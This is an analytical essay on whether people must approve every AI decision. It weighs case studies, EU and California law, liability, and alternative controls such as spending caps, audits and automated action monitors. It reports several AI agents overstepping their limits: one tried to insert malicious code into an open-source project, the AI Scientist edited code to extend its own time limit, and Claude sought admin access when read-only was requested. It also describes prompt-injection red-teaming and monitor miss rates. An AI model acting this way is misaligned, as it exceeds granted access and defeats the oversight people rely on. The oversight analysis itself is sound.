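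Petrov had only minutes, and little information beyond what the system gave him. But he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. He knew something that the system's designers hadn't given it. He later said he had never been certain.

Petrov didn't have the power to launch anything, though people often describe him as the man who refused to launch. He supplied information to people who would advise the Soviet leadership, so he wasn't the final approver. Nobody knows whether he prevented a war, because his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation if he had reported an attack.

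Even so, Petrov's case strongly supports the narrow claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that a person must always decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. No record of safe operation could be long enough to justify leaving that decision to a machine. The case isn't evidence about routine decisions. Petrov also thought that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the alarm on as real, so his success is very weak evidence of how often officers in that job would catch a false alarm.

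The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the more recent case. During a July 2026 test by the institute, an AI agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it.

Final approval worked as intended here. Open-source maintainers are better placed than most to give it because they usually know the code well, have reason to be suspicious of strangers, and can leave a proposed change waiting for weeks if they have doubts about it. This too is selective approval, since they approve what enters the project and not every step a contributor takes beforehand.

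The refusal supports the claim that human approval helps. It may also support the narrower claim that approval is necessary for unfamiliar code from strangers, but only if automated scanning or testing in isolation would have missed the problem, which is hard to know.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Did a person have to approve? | Would a careful reviewer have caught the error? | Would another control have caught it? | What the case supports |
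|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Yes, for denials | In at least one case | Probably, through outside review of a sample | Refutes sufficiency, if the reports are accurate |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Yes | Almost certainly | Partly, through an automatic search for each citation | Refutes sufficiency |
| Robodebt | Not for each debt in the online phase | Yes, if free to reject the averaging | Yes, through a proper trial or accurate legal advice to ministers | Approval can help, with weak support for necessity |
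| Replit | Only because the user told the agent to ask | Probably | Yes, through separate databases | Neither claim |
| Petrov | Others had to approve a launch | Petrov did | Perhaps, through radar or his superiors | Necessity for nuclear launch |
| The maintainer | Yes | The maintainer did | Perhaps, through automated scanning | Approval can help, and may be necessary for strangers' code |

None of these cases shows that a person must approve *every* decision. The two that best support the claim that human approval is necessary involve only decisions where either the stakes are enormous or the work comes from someone there is no reason to trust.

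The investigators of these failures didn't ask for a human to approve every decision either. The Royal Commission recommended a clear way for people to challenge automated decisions, plain explanations, rules that independent experts can inspect, and a body to monitor and audit the systems. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission also wanted "human agency" at the centre of the systems, which is compatible with all of these recommendations. AISI is tightening its agents' internet access and introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. It was uncomfortable that in several cases only people's vigilance, not a reliable technical barrier, had prevented a worse result.

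### What case reports can't show

These cases are a poor guide to how often approval works, because journalists and courts hear about an approval step when it fails badly. If the manufacturer's clerk notices a duplicate invoice and refuses to pay it, nobody reports or counts it. Petrov's decision stayed secret for years, and the public knows about the maintainer's refusal because AISI was investigating its own agents.

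The same is true of automated systems that work correctly. A Royal Commission won't investigate a welfare agency that calculates payments correctly without a person approving each one. Reported failures therefore make both human approval and automation look worse than they are, and there is no reason to think the two distortions cancel out.

Counting reported failures doesn't show which arrangement is safer unless we also know how many organisations use each. Suppose newspapers report ten serious failures at companies where a person approves everything, and five at companies where nobody does. Approval would look twice as dangerous, but if 10,000 companies use it and only 1,000 don't, the reported failure rate is 0.1% with approval and 0.5% without. Waymo's crash figures are much more useful than a collection of crash stories because they include the number of miles driven.

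Hindsight also makes it easy to overestimate what a careful lawyer would have caught. The reviewer has to find the nonexistent case among dozens of real ones, without knowing whether there is one. I would be less confident in my answers to the third question in the table if they had to cover everything else the reviewer approved that day.

Case reports can still refute the claim that human approval is sufficient for safety, because a single serious harm from a decision that a person approved is a counterexample, however many other approvals went well. A counterexample to the claim that approval is necessary would be a safe deployment in which a human didn't approve every decision, so a collection of failures is the wrong place to look for one.

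An organisation can collect some of the missing evidence itself. The manufacturer could have its clerk record every payment she refuses, then check later whether each one was wrong. After a year it would know how many bad payments she had stopped and how many good ones she had delayed. It still wouldn't know how many bad ones she had approved, unless it also planted some to test her.

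## What the law requires, and who answers for a mistake

Whether the law requires human approval is a separate question from whether safety requires it. From July 2027, a California employer will break the law if it fires someone solely because of an AI system's output, even if the output is accurate. But the manufacturer with the invoice agent could probably let it pay suppliers without human approval and break no AI law, even if the company lost a lot of money.

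### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI. It applies only to "high-risk" systems, mostly those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, or built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that pays invoices is almost certainly not covered.

The article's current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, remain aware of automation bias, interpret, override or reverse its output, and stop the system safely.

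Nothing in that list requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. The power to reverse an output implies that the output may already have taken effect. Oversight has to be proportionate to the risk, so some systems may need a person's final approval in practice. For others, it could be enough to have someone monitoring who understands the system and has a working stop button.

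Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after providers meet the Act's other requirements. EU lawmakers wrote it for some of the riskiest AI they permit, but they didn't require a human to approve every decision. This is modest evidence that such approval isn't necessary for safe deployment, though lawmakers can be wrong about safety.

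They did require final approval for some biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name in a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. One of them can be the person operating the system, according to a recital of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to someone's detention.

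The European Commission's *Article 26*, in a version from before the July 2026 amendments, bars police from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on a biometric match from recorded footage. It also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

These high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

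These requirements may also ask too much of the overseer. Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025) argues that Article 14 presumes people have almost superhuman abilities. Article 14's treatment of automation bias seems particularly weak. The dermatology physicians who accepted wrong answers had looked at the AI's sources first, and awareness of automation bias probably would not have told them which sources to distrust.

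### When a credit score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closer to requiring human approval. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Paying a company's invoice normally isn't a decision of this kind.

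An organisation can still fully automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome. A lender whose applicants have consented could therefore refuse loans automatically and have an employee review a refusal only after the applicant objects.

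The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank could pay an employee to click "refuse" whenever a score is low, and then say that a human made the decision. Crootof and colleagues write that the law encourages organisations to put a human in the loop in several ways, including by shielding decisions from challenge when a human is involved.

The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) made this harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, which wouldn't fully explain her score. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

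The court disagreed. It explained in *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), a press release on the ruling, that the score is itself an automated decision, prohibited in principle, if clients give it "a determining role" in granting credit. It left a German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

*Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, concluded that bank staff's involvement didn't matter because they followed the scores in almost all cases. That seems to be the natural reading, although the ruling was about SCHUFA's scores, not how thoroughly a bank employee has to review them.

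But a high rate of agreement with the scores doesn't show whether staff reviewed cases carefully or simply accepted the scores. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts has the same limitation. To show that its staff were really deciding, a bank would need better evidence, such as what they looked at, how long they took and why they departed from the score when they did.

The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier by moving away from Article 22's general ban, according to a February paper by AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels. A month later, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a draft from the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, had apparently dropped the change, and welcomed this. Article 22 still applied at that point.

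### California's law on firing and discipline

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its rules on human review cover only decisions to discipline or fire employees. The statute's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. An employer that relies *primarily* on one must have a person corroborate the result, and can't use the result if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

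This is final approval, and the law is unusually clear about what the approver has to do. She can use personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses, but she can also use the same data as the automated system. Suppose a delivery company's software recommends firing a driver for long unexplained stops that were actually recorded by a faulty GPS unit. A manager who checks the GPS records will see the same stops and approve the firing, just as the manufacturer's clerk approved a fraudulent payment because it matched a record that the agent had already changed. Talking to the driver would probably reveal the error, but the law doesn't require it.

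National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) notes that the statute doesn't define "primarily relies" and predicts lawsuits over the phrase. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $100, an employer that cared only about this penalty would save money by skipping reviews whenever the chance of paying it was below one in five. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, so the risk is larger than the penalty alone. Earlier versions of the bill would have let workers sue for damages, but CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators removed that provision.

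In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill that would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). California has also barred hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports.

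### Which rules demand final approval

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What a person must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Those of high-risk systems | Oversee, with the power to override and stop | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, two-person rule | Acting on some biometric matches | Give final approval, twice, with exceptions | December 2027 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Those with serious effects on an individual | Take a real part in the decision or, under some exceptions, review it on request | Already |
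| California's SB 947 | Firing and discipline based primarily on AI | Give final approval after corroborating the result | July 2027 |

None of these rules covers every AI decision, or even every important one. EU platform law lets companies remove posts automatically and requires qualified staff only when a user complains, as Verfassungsblog describes. A California proposal would have gone further by requiring human approval before AI carries out actions, but only in critical infrastructure.

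A customer contract might also require a named person's signature, and state laws like the ones behind Cigna's signed denials might require a doctor's. But a company has to identify which rule requires approval of which decision, rather than cite "the law" as a reason for having someone approve everything its AI does.

### Who pays when nobody approved the answer

Some people want a human to approve AI decisions mainly so that someone is accountable. An AI system can't pay compensation, lose a professional licence or go to prison. If a person has to sign off on each decision, a victim knows whom to question, and that person has a reason to be careful. Without a signature, the company that made the system, the company that bought it and the employee who set it up can all blame each other.

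An organisation can be liable for an answer that no employee approved. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow customers to apply after travelling, and Air Canada refused the refund.

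In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

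An employee's approval wouldn't have strengthened Moffatt's claim, only given Air Canada someone to discipline. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though, and the case was easy because Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer. Someone harmed less visibly by an AI system may be unable to show how it happened. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a new EU directive on product liability helps by making courts presume the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. Good records of what the system did would probably also help such a person more than an approver's name would.

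A human check can still matter when a court has to decide whether an organisation took reasonable care. Htin uses the Learned Hand formula, named after an American judge, which treats a party as negligent if it leaves out a precaution and:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm, and L the size of the loss. The formula assumes that the precaution would prevent the harm. Since a reviewer catches only some errors, P × L should also be multiplied by her catch rate, d:

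B < d × P × L

Suppose an accounting firm uses an invoice agent to pay its clients' bills, and one payment in 1,000 is wrong and can't be recovered. A review takes three minutes and costs €1.50, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors, the same share as Anthropic's testers did. Reviewing a €40 bill prevents an expected loss of about half a cent, while reviewing a €400,000 bill prevents about €54. A review saves more than it costs when the payment is above about €11,000. On these assumptions, the firm would be careless not to review payments above that amount and would waste money reviewing smaller ones.

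Courts rarely have such precise numbers. Htin argues that B may not be definable when an AI finds patterns that a person can't see, because no amount of effort would let a doctor verify them. But where the formula applies, it supports selective approval.

### The person nearest the machine

The accountability argument also assumes that the approver is the right person to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish challenged this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that in an automated system the nearest human often absorbs the blame for events they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

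One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but it appeared closed to the operators because a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many people blamed the operators for misunderstanding the situation, but the engineers who designed the panel had much more control over whether anyone could understand it.

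Htin applies the idea to the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver, who was supposed to be monitoring it, was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. She later pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and received probation.

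The driver could have watched the road and braked, so it isn't unfair to hold her partly responsible. But Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that hardly ever needed her, a job that people are known to do badly. Htin goes further and says that regulators who require a person to do something she can't reliably do are effectively requiring her to fail.

Elish's objection may apply even more to an approver than to a monitor, because an approval leaves a record with someone's name on it. After a fraud, the manufacturer's log would show that the clerk approved the payment at 11:42. It might not show that she had 60 other payments waiting, or that somebody else had decided not to give her the supplier's phone number. A company that wants real accountability should therefore also record who chose the approver's workload, screen and time limit, and make that person answer for those choices.

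### Whether oversight rules do what they promise

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies make it easier for governments to justify using faulty or controversial algorithms, because a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes.

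The second problem is worse than the first. A useless check that nobody relies on only wastes the reviewer's time, but if officials approve a risky system because they are counting on the check, the check leads to harm that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

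This would be demanding, but an agency could get some of the evidence by testing its staff with planted errors, as the manufacturer could test its clerk. The test should compare the algorithm and its overseer with what the agency does now, not with perfection, because an agency that fails might go back to having officials decide unaided, and officials make mistakes too. Private companies don't answer to voters, so the public review doesn't apply to them, but a finance director could reasonably ask for the same evidence before relying on a clerk's approval.

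Crootof and colleagues think lawmakers often make a more basic mistake, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that an algorithm is bad at something, such as handling unusual cases, so they add a human who is good at it and expect to get the strengths of both. But people behave differently when they work with a machine. Someone who can spot a fake invoice on her own may miss one the agent has already marked as genuine.

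Their solution is to regulate the human and machine as one system. Lawmakers would first decide what the human is for, then set rules for the technology, the person's working conditions and the surrounding organisation. The proposal draws on how railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices are regulated. Htin mentions, for example, that US rail regulators require workers who use automated train control to learn its limitations. The paper's three authors disagree strongly about how good algorithms are, which makes their agreement on this point more impressive.

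They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what not to do. The final Act partly does what they want by requiring that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. California's law also partly does so by specifying how to corroborate a decision. Neither law limits how many cases a reviewer may handle in an hour, though such a limit might matter more than anything the two laws do specify.

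### Dignity and the right to object

The best reply to Green's criticism is that a duty to involve a person can be worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce errors. In a press release from Senator McNerney's office, Lorena Gonzalez, whose union federation sponsored California's law, urged the governor to sign it and "protect the dignity of work". She objected to workers being "fired by AI" even if the AI made no mistake.

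Someone who loses her job or her benefits may reasonably want to put her case to a person who can understand it and change the outcome. She may have a reason the software has no place to record, such as having missed a week of work to care for a dying parent. Even if the decision stands, someone has heard her and had to justify it to her. The GDPR's rights to express a point of view and contest a decision protect this interest, which a study of error rates wouldn't measure.

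This argument doesn't excuse rubber-stamping. A manager who confirms a dismissal in five seconds gives the worker no more of a hearing than the software did, and telling the worker that "a human reviewed the decision" could make the treatment more insulting. If dignity is the reason for involving a person, that person needs more time and authority than an error-checker would.

Dignity also doesn't always require a person to approve a decision in advance. If software refuses a customer a refund, she loses little as long as she can reach an employee the next day who has the authority to overrule it. A worker who loses her income, or a welfare recipient who gets a debt notice like those in Robodebt, has much more reason to want a hearing before the decision.

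The argument also doesn't apply to most of what an AI agent does, such as opening an email, running a test on some code or paying a €40 bill for printer paper, because these actions don't put anyone's dignity at stake. It supports human approval of certain decisions about people, and would do so even if the software never made a mistake.

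## Which other controls can replace approval of every decision

The law lets the manufacturer decide how to control most of what its invoice agent does. If the clerk stops approving every payment, other controls have to handle duplicate bills, misread totals and criminals who send new bank details. No single control handles all three, so the company needs to use several and know what each one misses.

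### Limits that work when nobody is watching

The agent needs to read the supplier records but not to change them. With read-only access, it couldn't redirect any money even if it treated the criminal's letter as genuine, because only staff could enter the new account number. An access limit like this is usually the strongest control, since it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fraud. But it can't prevent harm that the agent does with access it needs, such as paying a supplier twice when its job includes making payments.

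Access limits also take work. Anthropic describes running Claude Code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, as safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. Staff who tire of this may give the agent access to everything, in the same way that many Claude Code users wrote rules that let almost any command run.

A spending cap accepts that some bad payments will get through and limits what they can cost:

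largest loss = daily cap × days until someone notices

With a payment cap of €50,000 a day, the company could still lose €1 million if nobody checks until an audit 20 working days later. A separate, lower cap for each supplier would limit the loss from a fraud that uses one supplier's name. Caps don't stop small duplicate bills that stay under the limit, and a genuine bill for €400,000 would exceed the daily cap, so the company needs another way to pay it.

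The agent must not be able to change any limit placed on it. Passi and Singh describe the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit during testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The manufacturer should therefore set its cap in the bank's payment system, where the agent can't alter it, rather than in the agent's instructions.

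The company can also make payments easier to reverse. Many invoices aren't due for 30 days, so the agent could hold each payment for two days with almost no downside. Meanwhile, software could send the amount and the last digits of the account number to the supplier's existing contact address. If a criminal had changed the account number, the real supplier would have two days to object. This fails if nobody reads the message, and some actions can't be reversed at all, such as emailing a confidential price list to a competitor.

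An automatic stop halts all payments when something unusual happens, such as three suppliers changing their bank details in one day. Like the circuit breakers in share trading, it works even if nobody understands what has gone wrong. But someone has to think of the unusual pattern in advance, and a single well-forged invoice would not trigger the stop. If ordinary end-of-quarter activity also triggers it, staff will learn to rubber-stamp the restart without checking what happened.

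### Monitoring and audits

A person who monitors the agent can notice a pattern that nobody wrote a rule for. But people are bad at watching a screen where hardly anything happens. Passi and Singh also point out that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and knows when to press it.

The clerk would probably do better with a daily list of the five oddest payments than with a live view of all 40. She can stop those payments only while they are in the two-day queue, so monitoring works much better when the company also makes payments reversible.

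An audit estimates how often the agent is wrong. If a share p of payments are wrong and the auditor checks n of them at random, then:

chance of finding at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of payments are wrong, the chance that 299 randomly chosen payments are all correct is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Checking 299 therefore gives the auditor a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. She can check slightly fewer if the batch is small. At three minutes each, checking 299 payments takes about 15 hours, whereas approving every payment takes about 43 hours a month.

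If all 299 are correct, the company can be fairly confident that the agent gets fewer than 1% wrong. That is a loose standard compared with the clerks' old record of one misdirected payment in 10,000. To be equally confident that the agent matches that record, she would have to check nearly 30,000 payments, almost three years' worth. These figures also hold only if she recognises every error she sees. If she recognises only half of them, she needs to check 598 payments instead of 299.

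Random audits give very little protection against a single disaster. Suppose one of the month's 870 payments is a fraudulent transfer of €400,000. A random sample of 299 has only a 34% chance of including it, and by then the money has gone. If the auditor checked every large payment and sampled the rest, she would be much more likely to find the fraud, but still too late to stop it. Audits are most useful against repeated mistakes, because finding one lets the company fix the cause.

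### An automated check on each action

Unlike a human approver, an automated action check doesn't get tired. For example, auto mode in Claude Code stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with 1,053 testers.

Auto mode applies fixed rules first. Actions that only read or search files run straight away. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because version control can restore them. Almost everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a second AI model before it runs. This model compares each action with the user's request and a list of more than 20 kinds of action to block. It doesn't receive Claude's own explanations, so they can't influence its decision.

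Auto mode always blocks some kinds of action, such as sending code or passwords outside the organisation, and companies can add others. Claude can try a safer route after a block, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually. If no user is available, the session ends. Manual approval is more likely to help at this point than usual, because the user has good reason to suspect that something is wrong.

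Anthropic describes a case from its own offices in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. The check blocked the attempt. A human approver could also have blocked it, but only if she knew what the role allowed.

At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful, but false alarms could also explain it. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from Anthropic's earlier test, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

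#### What outside testers found

Two outside organisations have tested auto mode, though Anthropic worked with one, commissioned the other and published both sets of results itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. It gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen.

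Across both sets of attacks, the share the check missed fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is better evidence, since a developer can tune a check to known attacks. The check caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% should overstate what the check would miss in ordinary work. But the check missed 17% of the real cases of Claude overstepping in Anthropic's March test. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user is the best person to say whether she agreed, so asking her what she meant may be more useful than asking her whether a command is safe.

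Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the programming tool Codex with an automatic reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

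None of the 720 attempts succeeded, but they were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and repeated runs of the same scenario aren't independent tests. If only the 72 scenarios count, the true success rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 4%. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so the result is also weak evidence that auto mode itself helps. That rate would be two out of 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts.

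Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. In an update dated 22 October, it said auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. Its test results cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works when an agent sends emails or books travel. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, so even a company that sells an alternative to permission prompts wants to keep some human approval.

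### Blind spots that a check shares with the agent

An AI model that checks another AI model may make the same mistakes. In March the check in auto mode ran on one of Anthropic's Claude models, so Claude and its checker had probably been trained in similar ways. Hiding Claude's explanations from the checker prevents Claude from persuading it, but this doesn't help if the same forged letter would fool both models.

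Suppose the manufacturer has a check that misses 10% of bad payments and adds a second that also misses 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of bad payments get past both. But if half of the first check's misses come from a blind spot that the second check shares, at least 5% get past both.

In Anthropic's results, the check missed 17% of the 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, but only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The check may share Claude's blind spots and so be worse at recognising the mistakes Claude actually makes. But the two sets contain different kinds of action, and with so few real cases the size of the difference is very uncertain.

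This is a good objection to relying on one AI model to check another, but it doesn't follow that a person should approve everything. People have some of the same blind spots, and Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the check missed. Adding a check that uses different information helps more, because its result doesn't depend on how convincing the letter is. A bank can compare the name on an account with the name on the payment, a simple program can look for repeated invoice numbers, and the clerk can phone the supplier on a number she already has.

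### Choosing which actions need a person

The company still has to decide which actions need the clerk's final approval. It could use this procedure:

1. List every kind of action the agent can take, based on its access and not its job description. Remove any access it doesn't need.
2. Ask whether someone would notice a mistake and could undo it before it did harm. If so, the action can usually run without approval.
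3. If not, ask how far one mistake could reach, in money, people or later decisions. If the reach is small, use caps and an automated check. If it is large, require final approval.
4. Ask whether the action could seriously affect a person's rights, for example by taking away someone's job or income. If so, require final approval whatever the answers to the second and third questions.
5. Ask how uncertain the case is. A new supplier, documents that disagree or a newly installed agent are all reasons to require approval for something that would otherwise run alone.
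6. Estimate how many approvals this creates, and whether the reviewer could recognise a mistake in each. If she couldn't, restrict the action or leave it to a person.

For the invoice agent, the answers might look like this:

| Action | Can the company undo it in time? | Reach of one mistake | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to an order | Yes | One invoice | Runs alone, with audits |
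| Pay €40 to a known account | Perhaps not | €40 | Runs under the cap |
| Pay €400,000 to a known account | Perhaps not | A serious loss | Final approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only before the next payment | Every later payment | Only the clerk can do it, after phoning the supplier |
| Stop paying a self-employed cleaner for suspected overcharging | Perhaps, but her rent may be due | One person's income | Final approval, after hearing from the cleaner |

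If this leaves 11 payments a week for the clerk to approve, she can spend 15 minutes on each and still finish in under three hours, instead of the ten hours it takes to approve all 200. The procedure prevents more harm than approving everything only if her better reviews make up for the bad payments that never reach her. The company can use the monthly audit to identify those payments and change the rules.

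#### What the industry advises

In May 2026, Singapore hosted an international AI safety meeting of AI companies, governments and academics. The resulting guidance on agents states that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer and more complex tasks. It recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual. Singapore's own framework for agents also recommends approval for actions that exceed limits set by the user.

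Microsoft told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. OpenAI's Operator agent asked the user for confirmation before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

Singapore's advice is close to the procedure for the invoice agent, but it treats effects on people as one kind of high stakes, not as a separate question. A separate question is safer because stopping a cleaner's payments isn't a high-stakes decision for the manufacturer, and a company that thinks mainly about its own losses could easily overlook the effect on the cleaner.

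The Singapore guidance also recommends relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense for ordinary mistakes, because an organisation can count them. However, a good record is weak evidence about rare disasters, and an agent that competently pursued the wrong goals might behave well until it had more freedom. The guidance says it doesn't address that danger. It also mostly collects what companies and governments already do or recommend, so it is better evidence that they agree on the advice than that the advice works.

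### Making the remaining approvals work

With 11 approvals a week instead of 200, the clerk has time to review each payment properly, but she may still not do it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't sway them. The clerk could use the order and the supplier's contract to write down the amount and account number she expects before she looks at the agent's proposal.

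Having reviewers form their own view first offers only limited protection against AI errors. The physicians in the dermatology experiment also answered first, yet they often gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance on AI. Forming an independent view can also take nearly as long as doing the job by hand, so it makes sense only for the most important payments.

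#### Approving plans and finished batches

Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that they think harder about plans. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach to finished work, in which the agent completes a logical unit and the reviewer then sees all the changes together. The clerk could review one list of large and unusual payments each Friday, with new suppliers at the top. She would be more likely to notice two bills for the same delivery than if she reviewed them on different days.

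But an agent may depart from a plan after someone has approved it. The company should therefore use software to lock the approved list, so that the bank pays exactly those amounts to those accounts.

The person who approves the list shouldn't gain from approving it. Mitchell and colleagues call this role separation. A purchasing manager who urgently needs a supplier's parts has a reason to approve its invoice without checking it properly, so the manufacturer should ask someone else.

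#### Rotation

EU rules let airport security officers examine X-ray images of bags for only 20 minutes at a time, and then they must take a break or change tasks. Some evidence supports this kind of limit. According to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, one study of officers at work found that when workload was high, their detection rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes, then fell faster as the shift went on.

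However, Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, found that officers can often work for longer. In a laboratory test, one group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes while another worked for an hour without stopping. The breaks did not affect how well officers detected prohibited items, though the group without breaks reported more distress.

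Buser then ran a four-month trial at an airport, where officers could examine images for up to an hour. Their detection rate fell over time only when they examined many images per minute. But they could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions averaged about 35 minutes, so the trial can't show that a full hour is safe for someone who isn't free to stop.

If the same is true of approvals, the manufacturer should worry more about how many approvals the clerk handles in an hour than about how long she has been at her desk. Rotation could still help keep her in practice at matching invoices herself if she moved between versions of the task with and without AI, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest.

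#### Planted errors

To find out whether any of this works, the company has to measure the clerk's catch rate. Airports do this with software that adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, records whether the officer notices and gives immediate feedback. These planted threats may also keep officers more alert by making targets less rare.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed how 728 officers at one European airport responded to about 1.2 million planted threats over four years. An officer had to see about 100 planted threats before the scores met a minimum standard of reliability for telling better officers from worse ones. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, need a higher standard, which took an average of 214 threats to meet.

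The scores also predicted which officers would find real prohibited items when auditors tried to smuggle them through. But officers caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted ones, so the scores overstated how well they would do against an actual smuggler. One reason may be that some planted threats look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) reports that officers judged 34% of a sample of the images to have visible flaws or show an unrealistic scenario.

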